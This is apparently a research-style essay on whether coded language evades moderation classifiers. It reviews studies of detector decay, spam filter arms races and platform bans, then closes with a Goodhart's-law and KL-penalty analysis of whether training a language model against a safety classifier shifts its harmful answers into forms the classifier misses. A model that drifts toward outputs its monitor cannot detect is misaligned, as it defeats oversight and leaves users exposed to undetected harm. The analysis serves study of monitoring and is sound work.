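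A euphemism wears out when listeners attach their feelings about the old word to it. Coded language can also stop getting past a filter once a moderator learns what it means or a program can detect it, even if its users are still happy with it.

"Unalive" has followed this second path. The word appeared in a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon as a joke about avoiding the verb "kill". TikTok users took it up several years later because they believed the platform suppressed videos containing "kill" or "suicide". The linguist Adam Aleksic has since described schoolchildren who write it in essays, where no filter checks for those words. In 2024 a museum in Seattle wrote on a placard that the musician Kurt Cobain had "un-alived himself", apparently out of tact.

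This spread makes "unalive" a poor measure of evasion. In 2021 a researcher could reasonably have assumed that most people who typed it on TikTok were trying to avoid a filter. Someone who types it now may have learned it as the normal word among friends, or may find "suicide" too harsh. If "unalive" starts to sound harsh too, the euphemism treadmill predicts that speakers will replace it, whether or not any platform has blocked it.

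### The codes that nobody counts

A researcher has to find a code before counting it, and each of these studies used a method that favoured certain codes or users.

| Study | Where the search began | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellor and colleagues | 17 restricted tags | Tags that did not resemble them |
| Gerrard | Plain words in Instagram profiles and Tumblr's recommendations | Accounts that avoided the plain words and that Tumblr did not recommend |
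| Chen and colleagues | The 100 words most typical of each topic | Rare substitutes |
| Magu and colleagues | Six known code words | Every other code |
| Moran and colleagues | Posts by vaccine-opposed users | People who had stopped posting about vaccines |

Failed codes are especially easy to miss. Suppose users invent 100 codes after a ban. Sixty never spread because nobody else understands them, and the platform blocks another 20 within hours. The remaining 20 pass the filter and spread. A year later, a researcher finds 15 of these. All 15 got past the filter, so evading it could seem easy, even though 80 of the 100 attempts failed. These numbers are invented, and we can't calculate the real rate because none of the studies above includes a count of attempts.

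The absence of the five codes that the researcher did not discover biases the record in the opposite direction. These codes are the most successful, because outsiders still haven't noticed them. The published cases probably overstate how often an attempt to evade filters succeeds, but they may also understate how much coded content is in circulation.

*Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) describes a system that searches for codes not yet on any list. It looks for words that stand in the same grammatical relations as known hate words. If people write "skypes" where they used to write a slur, the system can propose "skypes" as a possible code. It still needs known slurs to start from, and enough people using the new word in similar sentences. It would not detect a goal weight in a profile or a particular style of photograph.

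Following people would avoid some of these problems. A researcher could list everyone who used a tag in the months before a ban, then read a sample of their later posts, whatever the wording. The list would include people who went on to change the spelling, drop the tag, move to another subject or stop posting. The researcher would still lose track of anyone who opened a new account under another name. Some users in Gerrard's sample had prepared to do this by announcing a back-up account in their profiles.

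## How fast do detectors fall behind?

Researchers can also train a classifier once and test it on posts from later months or years. Its scores usually fall, and the drop has at least three possible causes. People may have disguised their words, the news may have brought up topics that the training texts never mentioned, or the share of harmful posts may have changed. Only deliberate rewording resembles the evasive drift predicted for a trained model, so we need to separate these causes before using the measurements.

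Most of the studies report a score called F1. It combines recall with precision, which is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0, for a classifier that finds no harmful texts, to 1, for a perfect one. In the invented example of 10,000 texts, the classifier flagged 280 texts, of which 80 were harmful, so its precision was 29%. With a recall of 80%, its F1 was 0.42. If the number of harmful texts doubled to 200 and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 160 harmful texts and about 198 harmless ones, and its F1 would rise to 0.57 even though the classifier had not improved. Some papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for harmless ones.

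### Less hate to find

In *Time of Your Hate* (2020), Florio, Basile and colleagues trained two models on about 11,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, many of them about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. One was a support vector machine, an older statistical method. The other was AlBERTo, a neural network already trained on a large collection of Italian tweets. They then tested both on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. AlBERTo's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.33, and the support vector machine's fell from 0.54 to 0.26.

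Both models caught a larger share of the hateful tweets in February than in September, so the results don't show hateful users increasingly evading them by changing their language. AlBERTo's recall rose from 54% to 71%, while its precision fell from 60% to 22%. Over the same months, the share of tweets that annotators labelled hateful fell from 32.5% to 8.6%. When harmless tweets become more common, they make up more of what a classifier flags, which lowers its precision.

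Florio and colleagues mention the falling share of hateful tweets as one likely factor, but they attribute most of the decline to changes in language and topics. We calculate from the September figures that AlBERTo flagged 54% of hateful tweets and 17% of the others. At those rates, its F1 in February would have been 0.32, compared with a measured 0.33. The same calculation for the older model gives 0.25, compared with a measured 0.26. The changed share is enough to explain the whole fall, although the models' error rates also shifted. By February, AlBERTo was flagging more tweets of both kinds, including 24% of those that were not hateful.

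*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell with each year of posts, from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. The paper attributes declines like this to models failing to keep up with new meanings.

The paper does not give the share of hateful posts in each year, but we can infer it from the scores of FLAN-T5-small. Its F1 on hateful posts was zero in every year, apparently because it labeled every post "not hateful". A model that does this has 100% recall on harmless posts, and its precision equals q, the share of posts that are harmless, so its F1 on harmless posts is 2q/(1 + q). That F1 was 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which puts q at about 50% and 71%, so the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%.

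Now suppose that GPT-4o flagged 80% of the hateful posts and 30% of the others in both years. Out of every 1,000 posts, we would get:

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 500 | 290 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 400 | 232 |
| Other posts flagged | 150 | 213 |
| Precision | 73% | 52% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

This approximate calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the changed share accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.16 that GPT-4o lost. We can also work out the model's detection and false alarm rates from its two published F1 scores, one for hateful posts and one for the rest. GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, so there is no sign that it missed more hate in 2022, but its false alarm rate rose from 31% to 36%. Its training data also ran until October 2023, after all the posts were written.

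A loss of precision is still a problem for anyone who uses the classifier. In February 2019, nearly four out of five of AlBERTo's flags were wrong, and a moderator would have had to sort through them. But the loss of precision is not evidence that hateful users had learned to evade detection.

### New topics

Florio and colleagues trained another copy of AlBERTo on about 10,000 tweets from the five months before February 2019. On the February tweets, this copy had an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.33 for the copy trained on older tweets. This difference is better evidence of ageing than the fall over six months, because both copies were tested on the same tweets. The copy trained on older tweets caught more of the hateful tweets (71% compared with 54%) but raised many more false alarms.

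*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) makes a similar comparison covering the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, about 17,000 of which moderators rejected. The researchers trained one classifier on the first year of comments and a control classifier on an equally large sample from the whole period. They then tested both on other comments from the last eight months.

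The F1 of the outdated classifier fell from 0.66 in November 2019 to 0.47 in June 2020. The control's F1 fell about two-thirds as much, from 0.69 to 0.57, even though its training data included recent comments. Outdated training data explains the remaining third of the outdated classifier's decline, and perhaps more, since most of the control's training comments were also old. The published scores appear to be averages over accepted and rejected comments, so they don't show how many more abusive comments got through.

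The timing suggests that the pandemic played a large part. Between February and March 2020, the outdated classifier's score dropped from 0.59 to 0.53, while the control's stayed at 0.64. The word "corona", which was new to the comments, appeared more than 3,000 times in March and April. Other new words included the German for "lockdown", "mask requirement" and "panic buying". People used these words because they were writing about the pandemic, and a classifier from 2019 had no examples of abuse on that subject.

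Justen and colleagues also divided the comments into five four-month blocks and tested classifiers trained on one block against the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 on later blocks but little or nothing on earlier ones, possibly because old stories recur in the news. Over a longer period, classifiers can do worse on older text too, as models trained on recent posts did on the early years of *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian posts from 2013 to 2022.

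None of these comparisons holds the share of abuse constant from month to month. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) splits each of five collections of posts once at random and once by date, and keeps the share of abusive posts the same in the training and test sets. The table gives the loss in macro-F1, in hundredths, when a neural network classified the latest posts instead of a random selection.

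| Posts | Period covered | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets, hate against immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.8 |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | 0.7 |
| English tweets, abuse in general | 10 days | 0.5 |

The Chinese comments cover by far the longest period but show almost no loss. Jin and colleagues suggest that a collection about sexism alone covers fewer topics and so changes less, though differences in language or in how researchers collected the posts could also explain the small loss. The table therefore doesn't give a yearly rate of decay.

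The large loss on English tweets is the clearest case here of a detector missing more abuse. Average recall for the two classes fell by 17 points, while precision fell by less than 4. OpenAssistant, a general chatbot model with no training on this collection, did better on the later tweets than on a random selection, so the later tweets were not simply harder. But the collection combines sexist and racist tweets. If one kind came mostly from the early months and the other from the late ones, the classifier would have been trained mostly on one kind and tested mostly on the other, even if nobody had changed their wording.

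A classifier can also go out of date when nobody has a reason to evade it. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a program that predicts which questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, will attract the most engagement. The paper scores the program by ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random popular question above a random unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a change in the share of popular questions does not affect the score. The score fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over 52 weeks without retraining. Most people who ask a question want it to be noticed, so deliberate evasion is an unlikely explanation.

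### New and coded words

To isolate the effect of new vocabulary, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The second sentence in each pair replaced one word with a recently coined word, such as "doomscrolling", so a reliable detector should give both sentences the same label. GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4% of pairs, the older GPT-3.5-turbo in 14.9%, and Perspective in 2.9%.

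The paper doesn't report how often the new word made a detector miss a hateful sentence and how often it made one flag a harmless sentence. A low rate of label changes isn't always good, since some models never changed a label because they gave every sentence the same one. Most of the new words had nothing to do with evading filters. Still, the experiment shows that an unfamiliar word can change a detector's answer, which someone could exploit by rewording a post.

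Familiar words can also cause problems for detectors when they acquire a second meaning, as "accountant" did on TikTok. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, listed 19 English words with both neutral and derogatory senses, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet".

Firoozfar and colleagues ran the most direct test of coded language, using 2,000 posts from October 2025 to May 2026. They trained two conventional classifiers to recognise posts containing coded language, then tested them on posts found with keywords absent from the training set. Both were right about 68% of the time. Answering "not coded" every time would have scored 55%, so learning some codes helped the classifiers only a little with others.

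Language models did better without any such training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of the posts correctly when its instructions included four examples, and 84.3% when they also described the taxonomy of coded expressions. Adding the same description improved Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 from 82.2% to 83.2% and DeepSeek V4 from 79.8% to 82.8%.

These figures count whole posts, and a model can classify a post correctly without finding every coded expression in it. The three models missed between 38% and 52% of the individual expressions without the taxonomy, and between 34% and 41% with it. Some kinds of code were also much easier to recognise than others. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 recognised 94% of the posts with altered spellings, but only 71% of those that used an existing word, such as "accountant", with a new meaning.

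The models had more difficulty with Chinese. On 800 of the reviews collected by Wan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found 12% of the coded expressions without the taxonomy and 36% with it. Sonnet 4.6, the best of the three, found 36% and 62%. General hate-speech detection also remains unsolved in less-studied languages. On Persian posts, GPT-5 without training examples reached a macro-F1 of 0.68 in *ParsHate*, compared with about 0.50 and 0.53 for two open models, LLaMA-3 and Gemma-3.

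Wan and colleagues got higher scores in their own tests, where detectors only had to decide whether a review contained any code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92% of the coded reviews, with a precision of 67%. But coded reviews were far more common in this collection (900 of 7,744) than in the unfiltered sample (19 of 5,391). If the test used the whole collection, Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of the ordinary reviews. At that rate, only about one in twenty of its flags would be correct in the unfiltered sample. The true share may be higher, because some of the ordinary reviews were chosen for the collection for their resemblance to coded ones.

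Learning each code from examples would not help much with rare ones, and 111 of the 184 different coded expressions in the reviews appeared only once. We don't know how quickly a detector's recall on coded language falls, because neither study tested one model on codes from successive years. Newer models may well recognise more of the codes in these collections, but that would not show how well they detect codes invented after their training.

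### How spammers responded to new filters

With spam, unlike in the hate-speech studies, there is a public date on which a filter began to look for a particular trick. SpamAssassin, a free filter, checks each email against hundreds of rules, such as one that looks for misspellings of "Viagra". Each match adds points, and an email with more than about five points counts as spam. The rules are public, so spammers can read them.

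In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six versions of SpamAssassin, released from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The new rules in every version except the newest matched less and less spam after that version's release. The January 2007 version matched more rules than any other version in over 65% of the spam from 2006, but in less than 30% of the spam from 2007. These percentages don't measure how much spam got through, because a version can match fewer rules than the others and still give a message enough points to block it.

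Tricks vary widely around the average. In 2006, Pu and Webb described two patterns in spam: extinction, where a trick disappears, and co-existence, where a trick remains in use even though filters can detect it. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, later defined these patterns formally and applied the definitions to 169,274 spam emails from a five-year period.

Some spammers put invisible web-page code inside a word, so that it displayed as "free" but reached simple filters in fragments. This trick became popular in 2003 and then slowly declined. Calais Guerra and colleagues interpret the decline as a response to detection, but SpamAssassin's rules against the trick came out in June 2004, several months after the decline began. Other filters may have caught it earlier. By contrast, spammers kept putting illegal characters in subject lines after SpamAssassin began detecting them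 in July 2003. Use of this second trick dipped, then grew, and did not fall for good until after 2008.

Tricks can survive after filters learn to detect them because some spammers use old bulk-mail software or still believe the tricks work. Even in 2010, the newest version of SpamAssassin was the best match for only about 60% of the spam. Sullivan's earlier analysis of 2,500 messages had concluded that spam changes slowly, despite its reputation for volatility.

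Most tricks became less common after SpamAssassin added rules against them, but the rules may not have caused all of the decline. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and some of these would have declined anyway. To measure a rule's effect, we would need to compare the trick it targets with similar tricks that no filter had begun to detect.

Some spam-filter rules work for a long time even though spammers can read them. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005) describes one, chosen to make this point, that matched 17% of the spam in a large collection from January 2004 to May 2005, and no legitimate mail. The rule looked for a particular format in the line that separates the parts of an email. Mailing software normally writes this line, so a spammer could reword the whole message without changing the line. A classifier that scores a chatbot's answers has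 only the text to check.

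## Does moderation reduce the harm or only change its wording?

Studies of spam and coded language leave out everyone who gave up, so they can't show whether moderation reduces the total amount of harmful content. To find that out, researchers need to compare people whose posts a platform removed with similar people whose posts it left up.

### Facebook's deletion threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues came close to this comparison with 412 million public Facebook comments that 1.3 million adults in the United States posted between June and August 2022. Comments that scored just above Facebook's deletion threshold for violence and incitement are nearly the same as those that scored just below it, so the people who wrote them should also be similar, apart from how Facebook responded.

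Deletion did not depend only on the threshold, so the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, the estimated effect of one deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

Users with no recent violation whose comments fell just below the threshold had, on average, 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion lowered this number by 0.12, or about half. It also lowered the number of comments users wrote by 4.6, from about 13, so some of the drop in violations came from people writing less. But writing about a third fewer comments of the same kind would have lowered violations by only about a third, so the comments they still wrote were also hidden or deleted less often.

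Over 28 days, the shortfall in comments shrank to 2.0 and was no longer statistically significant, while the reduction in violations reached 0.19. People went back to commenting about as much as before, but Facebook removed fewer of their comments. These totals are cumulative, and more than half of the 28-day reduction in violations occurred in the first week. The effect probably weakened after that, although the later totals cover fewer users and are less precise.

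Facebook had usually hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares hiding a comment with deleting it and issuing a warning. Hiding a comment had no significant effect compared with leaving it visible, perhaps because many authors never noticed that Facebook had hidden their comments.

### Counting violations with the same filter

The study counted a later violation only if Facebook hid or deleted the comment. If one user stops threatening people after a warning and another continues in words that the classifier doesn't recognise, Facebook removes fewer comments by both, and the study cannot distinguish them. The researchers checked whether users were rewording comments to score just under the threshold, and found no unusual cluster of scores there. This supports the comparison between the two groups, but the check wouldn't detect a switch to coded threats, which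 might score close to zero.

We can estimate how much rewording it would take to explain the whole effect. If we assume that Facebook catches 95% of plain threats and 20% of coded ones, then 1,000 users just below the threshold with 230 removals in a week would have written about 242 plain threats. To bring removals down to 113 by rewording alone, they would have to put 156 of those threats, nearly two-thirds, into code within a week of a first warning. That seems unlikely, given how rarely the creators in Zhao's study disguised even words about killing, although those creators had not just received a warning.

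The behaviour of other people in the same thread is better evidence of a real reduction. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment led to 0.95 fewer later removals, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. The reduction was still 0.88 when the researchers left out the author of the deleted comment. Facebook gave the others no sign that it had deleted anything, so they had no new reason to write in code. They probably had one fewer hostile comment to answer. They also wrote about seven fewer comments per thread, so part of the reduction comes from the conversation being shorter. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads.

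In a Twitter experiment reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), users who saw a prompt to reconsider an offensive tweet cancelled it 9% of the time and revised it 22% of the time. Only 37% of the revisions were less offensive. Out of 100 such tweets, people dropped 9, softened 8, changed 14 without making them less offensive, and left 69 as they were. The 14 may include both disguised insults and corrected typos. A prompt also gives people less reason to disguise their words than a threat of deletion would.

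### Two rounds of bans on Reddit

In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking fat people, and r/CoonTown, a forum for racist abuse of Black Americans. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) took the 100 words most distinctive of each forum before the bans and kept only those that raters judged to be mostly hateful, 18 for the first forum and 23 for the second. They then matched each former member with a Reddit user of similar account age, popularity and activity. Relative to these users, members who stayed on Reddit used the listed words 91% less after the first ban and 81% less after the second.

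The researchers drew up the lists from posts written before the bans, so the lists could not include words that members coined afterwards. The earlier totals also included posts in the banned forums. Closing a forum would therefore lower the totals even if its members' behavior elsewhere did not change.

The results from other forums are more informative. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 forums where former members of r/fatpeoplehate at least doubled their activity, and 275 where former members of r/CoonTown did. Neither these members nor the existing users of those forums began using significantly more of the listed words. Members also set up copies such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed them or they died out within weeks. The abuse did not simply move to other parts of Reddit, at least not in its old vocabulary.

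In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 more forums under a new rule against hateful content. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, looked only at comments outside the banned forums. Former members of those forums used about 20% fewer slurs after the ban, and most of this drop remained when the researchers compared them with other people in the same discussion.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko's dictionary included common misspellings, but they accept that users may have invented new words. They doubt that this explains the result, because the ban was sudden and members would have had to agree on a new vocabulary. Reddit had also punished forums, not individuals, so a member gained little by disguising a slur. The decline took about ten weeks to level off. They interpret this as members gradually losing habits picked up in the banned forums, though a new vocabulary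 could also take ten weeks to spread.

In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) used the toxicity classifier Detoxify to study the same ban. The average toxicity of regular members who stayed on Reddit fell by only 4%, and about 5% of them became much more toxic. We would expect a large drop in slurs but a small drop in toxicity if people replaced slurs with other abuse. But toxicity scores also reflect ordinary swearing, which Reddit had not banned, and the two studies selected different users. Cima and colleagues also report that 15.6% of members stopped using Reddit, compared with about 2% of other users, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no difference in departures.

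### Moving to another site

Some members of the banned forums went to Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 180 interactions in Voat's version of FatPeopleHate in the 90 days before Reddit's ban and 46,750 in the 90 days starting with the ban. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) also found that people who moved from Reddit to Voat mainly joined Voat's versions of the banned communities.

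This growth was small compared with activity on the original forum, which had 1.2 million posts and comments between January 2015 and its closure in June. At that rate, the forum would have had about 680,000 in 90 days, so the activity on Voat replaced roughly 7% of that total. The true share may be higher, because some members probably went to other sites or posted elsewhere on Voat.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two Reddit communities to websites that their own members had set up. One was r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was r/Incels, for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. After the move, daily posts fell by 55% of the earlier average for the first community and 73% for the second, and both attracted fewer newcomers. The people who moved had been unusually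 active on Reddit, but even they posted less than before.

The Trump supporters' posts became more toxic and hostile, while the other community showed little significant change. The Trump supporters may have become more extreme, or the milder members may have stayed behind. People may also have written more openly once they no longer had to worry about Reddit's rules. In that case, a toxicity classifier would detect more hostility on the new site even if people were no more hostile than before.

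Some people who move to a fringe site after a ban also stay on the original platform. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) found that after three bans, people active on both Reddit and a fringe site behaved worse on Reddit than those who used only Reddit. Other former members joined a recovery forum, r/exredpill. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) estimates that banning two communities hostile to women brought the forum 46 and 21 additional members. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a ban can lead some people to reconsider their views.

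### Strict and lax platforms

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on platforms with different rules. TikTok redirected searches for pro-anorexia content to mental-health resources, and Reddit had banned forums that glorified anorexia in 2018. In March 2023, Twitter still allowed users to search for its pro-anorexia community.

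People on Twitter, TikTok and Reddit described their distress and received support. But content glorifying anorexia was widespread on Twitter, where users formed tight groups with few connections to others. Discussions on TikTok and Reddit focused more on recovery.

This pattern fits the idea that strict moderation reduces harm, but the search method may exaggerate the difference. Lerman and colleagues searched Twitter and TikTok for the same words, including "thinspo" and "proana". TikTok users had more reason to avoid those words, and the search would miss altered spellings like those Chancellor and colleagues found on Instagram. People who want pro-anorexia content may also choose Twitter because it is easier to find there. In that case, strict rules elsewhere would move some of the content to Twitter.

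### Stopped, moved, reworded or unchanged

When a platform starts to enforce a rule, someone who would have written a harmful post can drop it, write it on another site, put it into coded language, or post it unchanged. The table shows two invented outcomes for 100 such posts. As before, the classifier catches 95% of plain posts and 20% of coded ones.

| | Stopped | Moved | Reworded | Unchanged | Flagged on the platform | Harmful posts on all sites |
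|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly compliance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Mostly evasion | 10 | 20 | 38 | 32 | 38 | 90 |

The classifier would have flagged 95 posts if everyone had ignored the rule. The platform therefore sees flags fall by 60% in both cases, but harm falls by 60% in the first case and only 10% in the second.

Facebook's removals and the word lists for Reddit mainly measure posts that were not reworded, so they show that plainly worded abuse became less common but not what replaced it. Ahmed counted activity that may have moved to Voat, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did the same for the two new websites. Chancellor and colleagues counted reworded tags. The cancelled tweets are the most direct evidence of people stopping, but people cancelled them after a prompt, not a penalty. In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues tracked the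 characteristic vocabulary of banned forums, which they treat as a sign of belonging to the group rather than a measure of harm.

Nobody has measured all four outcomes for the same people, so we can't say how much of the harm stopped. But rewording alone explains the evidence poorly. Most of the warned Facebook users would have had to learn a code within days, and rewording doesn't explain why people who received no warning also broke the rules less.

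### Reading what the classifier missed

People could separate these outcomes by labelling a random sample of all comments, including those with low scores. In the Facebook study, labellers would read later comments by users from both sides of the threshold, without knowing which side each user came from, and mark every threat as plain or coded. If coded threats increased as plain ones declined, at least some users had reworded them. If plain threats declined without an increase in coded ones, users had either stopped or gone elsewhere, and the researchers would need a sample from the sites where they might have gone to tell which.

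Labellers who didn't know the community's codes would miss the same comments as the classifier. Developers face the same problem when they train a language model against a classifier and then use that classifier to measure the remaining harm.

Harmful comments are rare, so a random sample consists mostly of harmless ones. Ahmed used a method that required less reading to estimate how often people on Voat discussed moving from Reddit. Keyword detectors first sorted the comments into groups, including one with no matches. A human coder then read up to 25 comments from each group, 609 in total, and Ahmed weighted each by the number of comments it represented. The narrowest detector, which looked for direct statements about moving, found only 13% of them, and 80% of its matches were wrong.

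Because of the weighting, a single doubtful label among the unflagged comments can change the estimates considerably. If 25 comments represent a group of 40,000, each one counts as 1,600.

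## Why would optimising against a classifier favour what it misses?

A spammer has a product to sell and can find out what a filter blocks. A language model's answers can shift towards what a classifier misses even without such a motive or knowledge. But the spammer's case is easier to understand, and researchers worked it out first.

### A spammer with a budget

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter weights each word by the logarithm of how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. The spammer can change words, but each change has a cost. The spammer's best strategy is to find the cheapest set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than a delivered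 message is worth.

The researchers simulated this spammer on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each delivered message and lost 1 for each changed word. They built a second filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy and estimated how likely each message was to be disguised spam.

| What the spammer did | Spam the ordinary filter missed | Spam the second filter missed |
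|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |
| Added innocent words | 481 | 93 |

When the spammer substituted synonyms, the ordinary filter's recall fell from 80% to 15%, and the second filter brought recall back to 66%. Both results come from an idealised setup in which the spammer knew every weight in the ordinary filter and the second filter knew the spammer's costs. The synonyms came from a dictionary database, so some of the altered messages probably read badly.

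When the spammer and the filter repeatedly adapted to each other, they never reached a stable state. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the retrained filter learned that these words now appeared in spam. The spammer then dropped them, so they looked innocent again in the next round of training, and the cycle repeated.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to people who are not malicious. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose its pupils. Parents who learned of this would buy books that nobody reads. In the model, a "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" then changes their data if acceptance makes the change worthwhile. The Jury is accurate if its decision matches what the Contestant was like before the change, because buying books doesn't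 make a child a better student.

If the Jury knows the costs, it can sometimes allow for them. Suppose a place at a school is worth 2 to a family and a book costs 0.02. The family will buy 99 books to get in, but not 100, so a school that wants only homes that already had 100 books can set its cutoff at 199. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs that work roughly this way. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a classifier that no small change would improve is intractable under a standard assumption.

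"Strategic Classification" gives the example of parents buying books to improve a child's chances of admission, which doesn't resemble rewording a text very closely. A respelling loses a writer few readers and an unfamiliar code word loses many, so a filter can't compensate for both by moving one cutoff. Keeping the filter secret doesn't solve the problem either, because outsiders can often learn how a classifier works from its decisions, as the paper points out. TikTok creators have to guess what the filter catches from a handful of deleted videos, while reinforcement learning uses the classifier's score on every answer.

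### Four versions of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and each can affect a classifier's score.

In the regressional version, the score is the true quantity plus some noise. Anyone who picks the lowest-scoring of many answers picks partly for low harm and partly for lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. On average, the true improvement is then a fixed fraction of the apparent one:

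true gain / apparent gain = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, so more optimisation always helps, but by less than the score rises.

The extremal version can do more damage. A classifier learns from ordinary texts, but optimisation may lead to unusual ones whose scores no longer track harm. In the causal version, someone changes a sign of the problem without changing the problem. If slurs usually accompany hatred, a classifier can learn to rely on them, but deleting the slurs from a hateful message leaves the hatred in place. The adversarial version needs another party with different goals, such as the spammer.

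El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising for a score depends on how often the score is very wrong. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation stops helping and "strong" when it makes things worse. Large errors that are not too rare make the strong form more likely, and a classifier's blind spot produces such errors.

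### The policy that training aims for

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate which answers training favours. For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. As before, r is the reward, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

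where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives log π₀(y) = log π*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. If we put this into the objective, the rewards cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π*. Gao and colleagues cite Korbak, Perez and Buckley, who interpret this as Bayesian inference with the starting model as the prior.

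For any two answers a and b, Z drops out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

An answer's rarity therefore works much like the spammer's costs. If one kind of answer starts at 1% of answers and another at 60%, the rare kind needs a reward higher by β × log 60 to become equally common. That difference is about 4.1 when β is 1 and 2.0 when β is 0.5.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Before training, 60% of a model's answers to some set of prompts are safe, 39% are harmful in plain words and 1% are harmful in code. The classifier flags 2% of the safe answers, 95% of the plain harm and 10% of the coded harm, and each flag carries a penalty of 5. For simplicity, each answer gets the average penalty for its kind: 0.1 for safe answers, 4.75 for plain harm and 0.5 for coded harm.

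With β = 1 and no other reward, the formula multiplies the starting shares by exp(−0.1), exp(−4.75) and exp(−0.5), giving 0.543, 0.003 and 0.006. Dividing each by their sum gives 98.3% safe answers, 0.6% plain harm and 1.1% coded harm.

Now suppose a second scorer rewards the model for being helpful, and some prompts ask for something harmful. A harmful answer might then earn 3 points more than a safe one. The table shows the best policy with and without these 3 extra points.

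| Payoff for harm | β | Harmful answers | Share of the harm in code | Flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 40% | 2.5% | 38% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.7% | 64% | 2.7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 99% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 26% | 64% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 75% | 99% | 9% |

Without a payoff, training reduces total harm by at least 96%, slightly more than it reduces flags. Coded harm makes up about 1% of all answers both before and after training. It accounts for most of the remaining harm only because plain harm has nearly vanished, so this is not evasive drift. Someone who looked only at the remaining harmful answers could easily conclude that the model had learned to evade the classifier.

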